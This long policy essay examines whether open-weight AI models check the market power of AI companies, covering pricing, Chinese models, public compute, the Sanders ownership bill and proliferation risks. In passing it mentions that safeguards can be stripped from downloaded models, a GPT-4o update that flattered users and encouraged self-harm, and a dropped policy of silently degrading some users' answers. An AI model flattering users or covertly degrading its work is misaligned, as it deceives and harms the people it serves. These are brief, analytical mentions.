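At least some customers do switch to cheaper models. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The Decoder also reports that American developers' prices per token kept rising while Chinese models' share grew, although one would expect American firms to cut prices if enough customers could credibly threaten to switch.

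The most likely explanation is that the leading firms are giving up the cheap end of the market and charging more at the top, where they have few rivals. A manager at Vercel, which hosts software for developers, told CNBC that customers had begun using the cheapest adequate model for any task that did not need the best one. This takes business from the leading firms, but it hardly limits what they charge for tasks that need the best model, such as the programming work whose buyers Menlo found insensitive to price.

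Prices might have climbed even faster without open-weight competition. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would charge if DeepSeek had published nothing, so the evidence that open weights restrain prices at the top of the market must be indirect.

Nagle and Yue found that customers often paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmark tests, which complicates the argument that open weights check monopoly. If these customers had all switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70%. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

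The total is less certain than the percentage because it depends on an assumed market of $35.1 billion, extrapolated from Menlo's surveys. Menlo later estimated that US companies had spent only $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025. Seventy per cent of that would be about $9 billion, though this excludes spending outside the US. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

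Nagle and Yue suggest that customers stayed with closed models because of switching costs, trust in a brand and wariness of foreign models, though they say their data cannot separate these explanations. The closed models may also have been better in ways the tests missed, in which case some of the apparent saving would have come from accepting worse work. Lock-in would make it hard for customers to switch to open models, while hidden quality differences would make open models weaker substitutes than they appear. The rapid growth of open models on OpenRouter since then suggests that some of the reluctance was temporary, at least among customers who were already set up to switch.

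### The objection that everything else stays concentrated

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker set out the best-known criticism from the left in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and a revised version in *Nature* (2024). They accept that outsiders benefit from being able to inspect, reuse and build on open models. But making a large model also takes compute, data, development software, and people to label the data and rate the model's answers. A few large companies dominate most of these. Even free software can benefit those companies. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the two best-known frameworks for building AI, and outsiders who learn them produce work that fits easily into the companies' own systems. Widder, West and Whittaker conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI, and that companies use the language of openness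 to win favourable regulation.

This objection is strong against the claim that publishing weights spreads the ability to train models, but much weaker against the claim that it gives customers an alternative. Airbnb doesn't need Alibaba's data or chips to stop buying from OpenAI. Events since 2024 also complicate the objection, because several Chinese companies now train models close to the frontier and publish them. Alibaba and Tencent are large firms, but they are not the incumbents that Widder, West and Whittaker chiefly had in mind.

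*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, published by the left-wing non-profit news site Truthout, responds to a July 2026 open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others called for wider use of open weights. It argues that releasing a model's weights gives the public access to a corporate product but no ownership of it, and gives workers and affected communities no say over data, computing infrastructure or how institutions use the model. The letter also asks governments to pay for computing access and datasets, which in Truthout's view would use public money to build markets for technology that private companies control.

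Truthout wants open weights to do more than check a monopoly. A second supermarket in a town limits what the first can charge, even though it gives shoppers no vote on how either one is run. Truthout accepts that open weights may make an institution less dependent on a particular model provider, and may give researchers in poorer countries "some genuine independence". The disagreement is mostly about whether that is enough. Truthout is right that open weights will not by themselves produce the shared prosperity promised in the signatories' letter, if that is what the signatories mean.

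Unequal access to computing power, data and expertise weakens the argument for open weights as a check on monopoly. Individuals can run small models, but companies and government agencies have the data centres, private records and specialists to get the most out of large ones. A bank that downloads a model depends less on OpenAI and may also become better at profiling its customers. Releasing weights can therefore reduce the power of AI companies over other institutions while increasing the power of those institutions over everybody else.

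Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google may also have signed out of self-interest. Companies that sell chips or rent out servers benefit when models are free, because every downloaded model needs hardware to run on. As competition among hosts removes the profit from the model, customers have more left to spend on computing. Amodei, whose company sells closed models and so has the opposite interest, similarly says that open weights shift power towards whoever has the most chips.

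An argument can be sound even when the people making it profit from it. In the short run, much of the saving from switching to open weights goes to customers. If switching cut a customer's bill by 70%, that customer would have to use more than three times as many tokens for hosts to earn as much as before. Many customers probably will, given how fast AI use is growing. Customers can also move their copy of the weights from Amazon's servers to a smaller host, so cloud companies face some competition too. Nvidia faces much less, since most hosts buy its chips.

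### What happens if the releases stop

If a check on monopoly depends on a company voluntarily releasing its weights, it can disappear when the company changes its mind. Meta is the usual example. It gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence. When it released Llama 3.1 405B a year later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open source the path forward for AI and explaining that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A year after that, Meta was among the first signatories of the letter in favour of open weights.

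Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to study why companies release open models. They modelled a market in which developers choose how open to make their models and application builders then choose which to adopt. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of what it costs the developer at the time. Developers must therefore expect to gain later, for instance because widespread adoption makes their model a standard. A company will have less reason to publish its models once it no longer expects that gain, or once it has enough users to start charging.

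Chinese developers may be reaching this stage. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Most Chinese licences remain generous for now. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights use the very permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

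A company that built its products on Llama 3.1 keeps its copy whatever Meta decides. That protects existing users but does not maintain competitive pressure, because closed models improve and a model from 2024 does little to restrain the price of one from 2026. Open weights limit monopoly power only as long as somebody keeps publishing models that are not far behind the leaders.

Open models are more likely to keep appearing if several companies publish them. When Meta hesitated, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot carried on, and developers moved to their models. To make American releases more dependable, the Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories seeking an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security should have to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. Without such a commitment, customers cannot plan around the next American release, and the Chinese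 publishers are all subject to Beijing.

### Trading one dependence for another

The committees compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised compute. Selling below cost until rivals give up and then raising prices is a familiar concern in competition law, and in this case a state might be funding it.

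*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models and better models bring wider adoption. Analysts at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on defence policy, argue that the resulting dependence on these models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing does anything to create it.

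The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks, because replacing a model is a much smaller problem than replacing the hardware in a national network. The committees write that replacing a model can take months of work. Airbnb's copy of Qwen runs in the United States, and Alibaba cannot switch it off or raise its price. DeepSeek's two busiest models had 38% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November, which would look alarming if the models were closed. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other companies can host its models and collect the revenue, and its share of tokens is not its share of sales.

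Downloaded weights still carry the influence of whoever trained them. The Manhattan Institute reports that in tests by a US government institute, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, even when the testers ran downloaded copies and wrote in English. Users can try to train this behavior out, but only if they know about it. The committees also warn of security risks that ordinary tests may miss, but Uren finds this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since the same could be true of any AI system.

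Dependence on Chinese models would matter most if American customers had no alternative, and the committees find that the United States currently lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. Some customers may soon switch anyway. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor can consider this partly because its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models, an advantage Airbnb does not have.

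In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee accepted that open-weight models offer "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". The committees do not want American companies to go back to relying on closed models, and they mainly recommend a national programme to build American open-weight models. They and the people they are trying to warn largely agree that open weights are a valuable check on monopoly.

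### Which kinds of power open weights reduce

Open weights reduce model developers' market power for ordinary work, such as answering customers or summarising documents, where several cheap models are good enough. They do little at the frontier, where customers who need the best model still have only a few sellers to choose from, and even less in the market for chips.

Open weights have a clearer effect on gatekeeping power. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff needed just one capable model that nobody else could make refuse their requests, whatever its price or market share. A company that ran its own copy of an open-weight model in June 2026 also kept that model when the US government suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5. The newsletter aicentral claims that American companies' use of Chinese models surged during the 18-day suspension. That is plausible, but the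 newsletter also reports that Chinese models had held more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic since February, so the suspension can explain only part of their growth.

This protection has limits. A company that rents servers can still lose access to them, and a developer can still reserve its best model for chosen customers. Governments also keep some control over who uses published models. The United States has banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and the Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Such a rule would discourage use, but existing copies would keep working.

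Open weights do little to limit the power to dominate a state, because a project far ahead of its rivals need not publish its best model. Even if it did, having more chips would let it run far more copies than its opponents. Published models would help defenders only if the models were nearly as capable as the leader's and the defenders had the compute to run many copies.

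## Public compute and public ownership

Critics who say that open weights leave chips and data centres under the control of the same few companies usually want public bodies to own or at least fund this hardware. The mildest proposal is for governments to give researchers time on existing computers. A public cloud, with machines owned by the state or universities, would go further. Some people also want public institutions to train their own model. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own a half stake in the companies that have trained the best models.

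### Research grants of compute

The main American grant programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, data or model access, and successful applicants use machines owned by federal agencies, universities or companies. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since the launch. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

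In September 2026 the NSF announced $35 million over five years for the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre for NAIRR with a partner in Texas. The money pays for a national portal, training and user support. Agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners contribute the computing separately. The pilot's machines added up to the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. If all 900 teams had shared them equally at once, each would have had five or six, fewer than the eight needed just to run Llama 3.1 405B.

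A Senate bill summarised by CongressDocket would have an office inside the NSF set NAIRR's budget and policies and report on it publicly each year. NAIRR would serve researchers, educators and students based in the United States. It does not limit what OpenAI can charge customers such as banks, so it does not reduce market power. It does weaken companies' control over who can study large models, because academics can do so without joining the companies that make them.

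The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, so one objection is that NAIRR subsidizes, or at least promotes, the firms whose power it should offset. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, warned in 2021, when NAIRR was still a plan, that building it on their clouds would strengthen them. The money involved is small. At $25,000 each, 5,000 H100s would cost $125 million, which is tiny beside Nvidia's sales, and the partners donate some of what they provide. Dependence is a better reason for concern, because companies decide what to contribute and can stop, and a student who learns on one company's cloud may well become its customer.

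### A public cloud

If the public owns the machines, it doesn't have to rent them from Amazon or Microsoft, though it will probably still buy the chips from Nvidia. Empire AI, a consortium of universities in New York that share computing infrastructure, is a $400 million initiative, according to advocates writing in CalMatters (2025). The European Union's EuroHPC programme has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and runs supercomputers that researchers can use for free. The EU aimed to have 15 "AI factories", which combine these machines with expert help for people building AI, by 2026. Britain has a £300 million AI Research Resource for researchers based in the country.

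In all of these, officials and academics decide who gets time, and the benefit goes mostly to universities and, in Europe, small companies. A public cloud could also reduce cloud companies' control over access to computing. A hospital that ran its open-weight model on public machines would not have to worry about a private provider ending its contract, though it would have to stay on good terms with the public operator.

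California's attempt has gone less smoothly. Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, provided for CalCompute, a cloud that the state would own and host, if possible within the University of California. That part of the law takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. State officials left CalCompute out of the budget in a May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group then formed a consortium to design CalCompute, with the approval of the Government Operations Agency, which was originally supposed to design it. The consortium draws on seven California universities and Empire AI, and its report is due on 1 January 2027. One group has been asking for private donations on Manifund to write the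 report that the law calls for.

A month after the budget review, Governor Gavin Newsom announced a contract that lets state agencies use Anthropic's Claude at half price. California evidently found it much easier to buy a closed model at a discount than to build an alternative. However, Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some of the state's colleges are building their own data centres and AI tools to rival ChatGPT, while still working with commercial providers.

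Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute consortium, told StateScoop that people across the state described a "feeling of helplessness" about AI, and that "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology". Whether a cluster of chips did that would depend on who sat on the committee that allocated the chips. The law gives labour organisations and consumer advocates some of the seats in the official consortium.

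### How public budgets compare with private ones

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count after their first-quarter results.

| Programme | Budget | Time the four companies would take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | 25 minutes |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | £300 million | About 5 hours |
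| Empire AI | $400 million | About 5 hours |
| EuroHPC | €7 billion over seven years | About 4 days |

EuroHPC is by far the largest of these. Its budget averages €1 billion a year, and the four companies planned to invest at roughly 600 times that rate. The comparison is crude because EuroHPC's supercomputers also do work unrelated to AI, and the companies' investment includes other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The gap would still be very large after any plausible correction.

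Whether public compute is "too small to matter" depends on what it is for. The four companies are mostly building capacity to serve customers, which a research programme doesn't need to do. A university team that wants to search an open-weight model for hidden loyalties may need only a modest number of chips, so a few thousand can support a lot of useful science. But Empire AI's entire budget would not pay for training a frontier model, since the full cost of a new one is in the billions of dollars, according to the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski.

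### A publicly built model

Switzerland has trained a model for far less money. Researchers at Swiss universities built Apertus on an existing public supercomputer, using appropriately licensed data. They published the first version in September 2025. It has up to 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier cite Apertus as an example of what they call an "AI Public Option". They want federal or state governments to have public institutions build and run models under democratic control. Private companies would stay in business but would have to match or beat the public model to win customers. Sanders and Schneier admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks, but they think it is far ahead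 of them in transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law, including copyright. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has also made the case for public AI.

A public option would limit market power as open weights do, with the same weakness at the top of the market. Cheap Chinese models already put pressure on prices for easier work, so another model at the level of Apertus would add little more. It would, however, give courts and hospitals a model whose origins they could check, from a publisher that no foreign government can direct.

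A public model might also be more dependable than a company's. Companies publish weights for as long as it suits them, as Meta showed, whereas a legislature could require a public institution to keep publishing. But legislatures change their minds too, and a budget cut would leave users with an ageing model.

Sanders and Schneier also warn against confusing public AI with "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. They regard sovereign AI as largely a sales pitch by technology companies, because the public can pay for such infrastructure without controlling it. Britain's recent promise of money for domestic AI hardware and companies could fund either. It would create public compute if the government bought computers and owned them, whereas grants or orders to British chip companies would build a domestic industry, which may still be worth having.

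### Konwinski's research commons

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, would go further than Apertus. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he does not argue for openness at all costs. But he complains that a handful of companies, in the name of safety, now decide who can work at the frontier and which research is allowed. He cites an Anthropic policy that could make its model's answers worse, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

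He proposes a "research commons" where the best researchers from many institutions could work at the frontier without joining one of these companies. It would need frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He thinks this would help safety as well as competition, because medicine and aviation became safer when many capable people could look for mistakes and challenge assumptions.

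Konwinski argues mainly from the history of the internet. Telecommunications and computing companies had every incentive to build closed networks, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the basic protocols open, so whole industries could grow on infrastructure that no single company owned. The comparison supports the general point that openness is a choice, but it is much less useful as a guide to paying for compute. Copying a protocol costs nothing, and a start-up in the 1990s did not need a billion dollars to use the web. A compute commons would be more like a particle accelerator, which somebody has to buy and then ration.

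Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes that relative scarcity will push researchers towards new architectures and alignment techniques that the companies overlook. That could happen, but it is hard to reconcile with his call for frontier-scale compute, which the commons would be short of. He also leaves open who would run the commons, who could use it, and whether it would publish the weights of a dangerous model. Whoever ran it would have to make the same decisions he does not trust Anthropic to make.

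### Public ownership of the companies

Bernie Sanders proposed a different remedy in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a *New York Times* essay of 1 June 2026. Two weeks later he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax equal to half the stock of every company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part. The shares would go into a public fund under a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could come from one party, and there would be seats for labour, AI safety and privacy, among others.

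*An End to AI Competition?*, by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, explains how the tax would work. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, giving the public half of the 200 and halving everyone else's stake. The commission would also place representatives on each company's board, who would have to pursue the commission's goals even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests.

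This is the only proposal on the industry's scale. Sanders estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay out 5%, or $350 billion, a year. That is a little over $1,000 for each person in the country, and nearly half of what the four big investors planned to invest in 2026.

The source of the cash is less clear. If the companies paid it as ordinary dividends, their other shareholders would be due the same amount, so the total would be about $700 billion a year from an industry in which some of the leading firms still lose money. The fund could sell shares instead, but selling 5% of its holding every year would cut its stake from 50% to about 30% within a decade, so the public would be giving up control of the companies in exchange for the payments.

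In his speech to a "pro-human assembly" on 15 September, which In These Times published as *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*, Sanders put more weight on control. He said the bill would have the public appoint half of each AI company's board, and he also called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. On 3 September he had announced a separate bill for such a ban and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. Sanders therefore shares the decentralizers' hostility to corporate power but not their remedy. When he introduced the ownership bill, he said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", which publishing model weights would make harder.

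*Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, makes the case for going further. It argues that if technology executives are right that their products will devastate the livelihoods of much of the population, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair to them. This is a decent reply to a complaint about fairness, but it does not show that a government would run the companies well, which is what most opponents doubt.

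### Would the state control the companies, or the other way round?

Nathan Sanders and Schneier support the senator's goals but think that public shareholding would give companies more influence over the government. A fund that owned half of Nvidia would gain from every chip Nvidia sold, so its managers would have a reason to favour weak regulation and rapid adoption. They cite Norway, where they think the state's financial dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. They would rather tax the companies, for example on data centres' energy use, and pursue the public interest through regulation and public models.

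They wrote ten days before the senator published his bill, which answers part of their objection. The commission must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability as well as financial solvency, whereas an ordinary investment fund mainly has to make money. The dividend still creates the incentive, though, because it is a share of the fund's market value. If AI stocks fell by half, so would the annual payment to each household, and few politicians would want to defend that cut. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) makes the point more bluntly, calling the plan a framework for a future bailout. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue AI companies, but Congress could still use other money.

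The American Action Forum worries more about the government overriding the companies. It expects officials to favour firms with good political connections, and companies to use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out newcomers. It also objects that one commission would sit on the boards of competing firms, which antitrust law generally forbids individual directors to do. The bill bars the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive behaviour, but its representatives would all have the same instructions, so it would be difficult to tell whether they were coordinating or just following those instructions. The $200 million sales threshold may also harm competition, because a start-up approaching it would have an incentive to stop growing or to sell itself to a company that had already paid.

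The two objections concern opposite failures, and which one happened would probably depend on who held office. The greater danger is political domination. Under the bill, one commission would hold half the votes in every leading AI company. It could block decisions but not impose them, and the party limit would help, but nothing in Sanders's summary would stop a president from dismissing commissioners who refused to cooperate. A head of state who wanted AI systems loyal to himself would then have one commission to capture instead of several rival companies.

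On the other side, the Fable 5 restriction showed how much power the government already has without owning anything. A commission that answered to both parties and decided by vote might use that power more carefully. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) considers the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans, so Congress probably won't test this soon.

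This problem is much milder with grants and public clouds. An official who decides which universities get chips can punish critics by turning them down, but a rejected researcher can still rent chips elsewhere. The risk grows with the share of the country's compute that the state controls.

### Public compute without public weights

Public compute is compatible with keeping dangerous models closed. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended making CalCompute a publicly owned resource where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and their safeguards. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verifiers would fund it. A laboratory could test a closed model there without anyone publishing its weights. Romo supports the recommendation but says that people want some control over the companies, and that safety testing is a small part of that.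 The sponsors of Senate Bill 53 had a similar range of aims. The California State Assembly's analysis lists Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI safety, alongside Economic Security California Action, which focuses on economic power.

Some opponents of proliferation object that public money could bring more developers to the frontier, perhaps including some careless ones. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the present programmes are too small to matter, since a cluster that cannot train a frontier model does not create a frontier developer. The objection would apply to Konwinski's commons if it got the compute he wants. Some people would avoid the problem by putting frontier work into a single publicly led project, but that would not decentralize AI.

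Much would depend on the conditions for using the chips. A public cloud could require everyone who trains a model on it to publish the weights, or forbid them to publish a model that fails a safety test. Under the law, the CalCompute consortium is to recommend rules for who may use the machines and for what. The law does not settle whether a team that wants to release a highly capable model should get time on them.

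## Proliferation: what changes when weights are released

Whether a team should publish a highly capable model depends on which capabilities would spread and who would receive them. That spread becomes proliferation when the capabilities are dangerous and nobody can supervise the people who acquire them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to do something the software's makers meant to prevent, such as reading a stranger's files. Anthropic gave the model only to selected security teams, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This spread a dangerous capability, but only to people Anthropic had vetted and could cut off. It would be proliferation if a criminal gang ran an equally capable model on its own machines.

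Supervision comes in degrees. A developer cannot supervise a hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, but the hospital is still subject to the law. Criminals can also use a closed model if the developer checks its customers carelessly, though the developer can close their accounts once it notices. Publishing the weights makes the model available to hospitals and criminals at the same time, and nobody can later withdraw it from the criminals alone.

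### Release, theft, distillation and independent development

A capability can spread even if the developer never publishes the weights. Weights are a file, so a thief needs only to copy them. In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into its network. Meta's first Llama model leaked. A spy agency that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so only one more organisation may end up with it, unless the thief publishes the file.

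Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. An imitator sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The imitator needs accounts with access to the strong model, but not its weights. The answers contain much of what the original developer paid to teach its model, including worked solutions to hard problems, so the imitator can save considerable time and money.

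Nobody outside the companies knows how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Researchers at Graphistry, a data analysis company, suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven.

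A White House memo of April 2026 said that distilled models can look as good as the originals on public benchmarks without matching them in general. dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* accepts that this used to be true but offers GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, as a counterexample. dualuse's security researchers tested both models on ten scenarios built from flaws they had found themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank, and GLM 5.1 did better overall. Ten scenarios are a small sample, but if GLM 5.1 really did outperform Claude Opus 4.6, its developer, Zhipu, must have added a lot of its own training or relied on distillation less than its accusers think. In either case, a ban on distillation would slow Zhipu down without stopping it.

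Independent development is the hardest proliferation route to close. Developers read the same research, hire from the same talent pool and buy similar chips, so several tend to reach the same ability within months of one another, even if one company keeps its work secret.

The routes can also combine. Zhipu may have distilled some of GLM-5.2's skill and developed the rest, and it made all of that skill available to everyone by publishing the weights. A company can therefore delay proliferation by keeping its own weights closed, but it cannot prevent proliferation alone. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning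 users.

Uren's conclusion holds for abilities that open-weight models already have. Withholding a better model still gives people time before an open-weight model catches up, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable systems, while concentrating power in a few companies and US agencies.

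### What a developer gives up by publishing

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version for everyone. OpenAI also publishes an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could stop offering it, but existing copies would still work.

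OpenAI could also publish a corrected version, and careful users would install it, but someone who uses a model to attack other people has no reason to install a version that is less helpful for attacks. Users also ignore updates to ordinary software, but doing so usually puts their own computers at risk, which gives them some reason to install the updates.

Developers also can't see what people do with private copies of a model, so they can't cut off criminals or warn their victims. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals who used Claude for hacking, and of what it called the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. It could do this because the attackers sent their requests through its service. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to run similar operations on private copies, with teams of AI agents breaking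 into networks while their human managers mostly wait. He thinks this matters more than any single feat of hacking because agents could speed up many kinds of criminal work.

Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and no known technique reliably prevents it.

An ability that the model never learned is harder to add later. Casper and colleagues review attempts to filter dangerous material out of training data. In some experiments, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, even after people tried to teach it to them, but a similar attempt on gpt-oss did not work. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attacking software and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

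After a model is published, one person may adapt it, a second may merge it with another model, and a third may host the result in a different country. Any of them could introduce a hidden flaw, and a court might struggle to decide who was responsible for any resulting harm. Casper and colleagues add that researchers often cannot tell how far a model has spread, which makes it hard to judge the downsides of a release even in hindsight.

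A developer can therefore publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a published one. When the consequences are uncertain, that is a reason to wait, though not a decisive one. Waiting deprives people of a model they could have used, and users also want models that can't be withdrawn. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the risk of misuse as "irreversible" but also lists the advantages of a model that its provider can't change or shut down.

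### How long the capability lag is

Three organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using different methods, and their estimates range from about three to eight months. A lag of years would give defenders much longer to prepare for what open-weight models could do.

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models take about three months on average to match the best closed model's score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A year earlier, it had estimated a lag of about a year by comparing models on individual benchmarks.

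The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs its own tests, places models on a common scale, and identifies which earlier American model an open one resembles. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

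AISI measured only hacking ability. One of its tests has 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a non-specialist could do to problems for experts. They cover finding flaws, breaking into websites, code-breaking and working out how a program functions without its source code. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier, whereas leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

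| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | Many benchmarks combined | About 3 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

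The estimates disagree partly because they cover different abilities and models. CAISI also found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability for the same model, so a single figure would hide the lag that matters most to people worried about misuse. Not every new open-weight model closes the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, above that model in hacking but well below the frontier.

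These figures compare the models themselves, but people don't all have access to the same capabilities. Anthropic reserves its best hacking models for vetted users, and the public versions have strong safeguards against hacking. For a criminal who would fail the vetting, a downloadable model that is four months behind the frontier may be the best one available. However, companies test models internally before announcing them, so the gap between an open-weight model and the best one in any laboratory is probably somewhat longer than the published lag.

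### What testers found in GLM-5.3

The most important test of these arguments so far is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu warned the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back its weights for two weeks. Zhipu then published all 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence.

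*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main results. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). A gap of that size could easily be chance.

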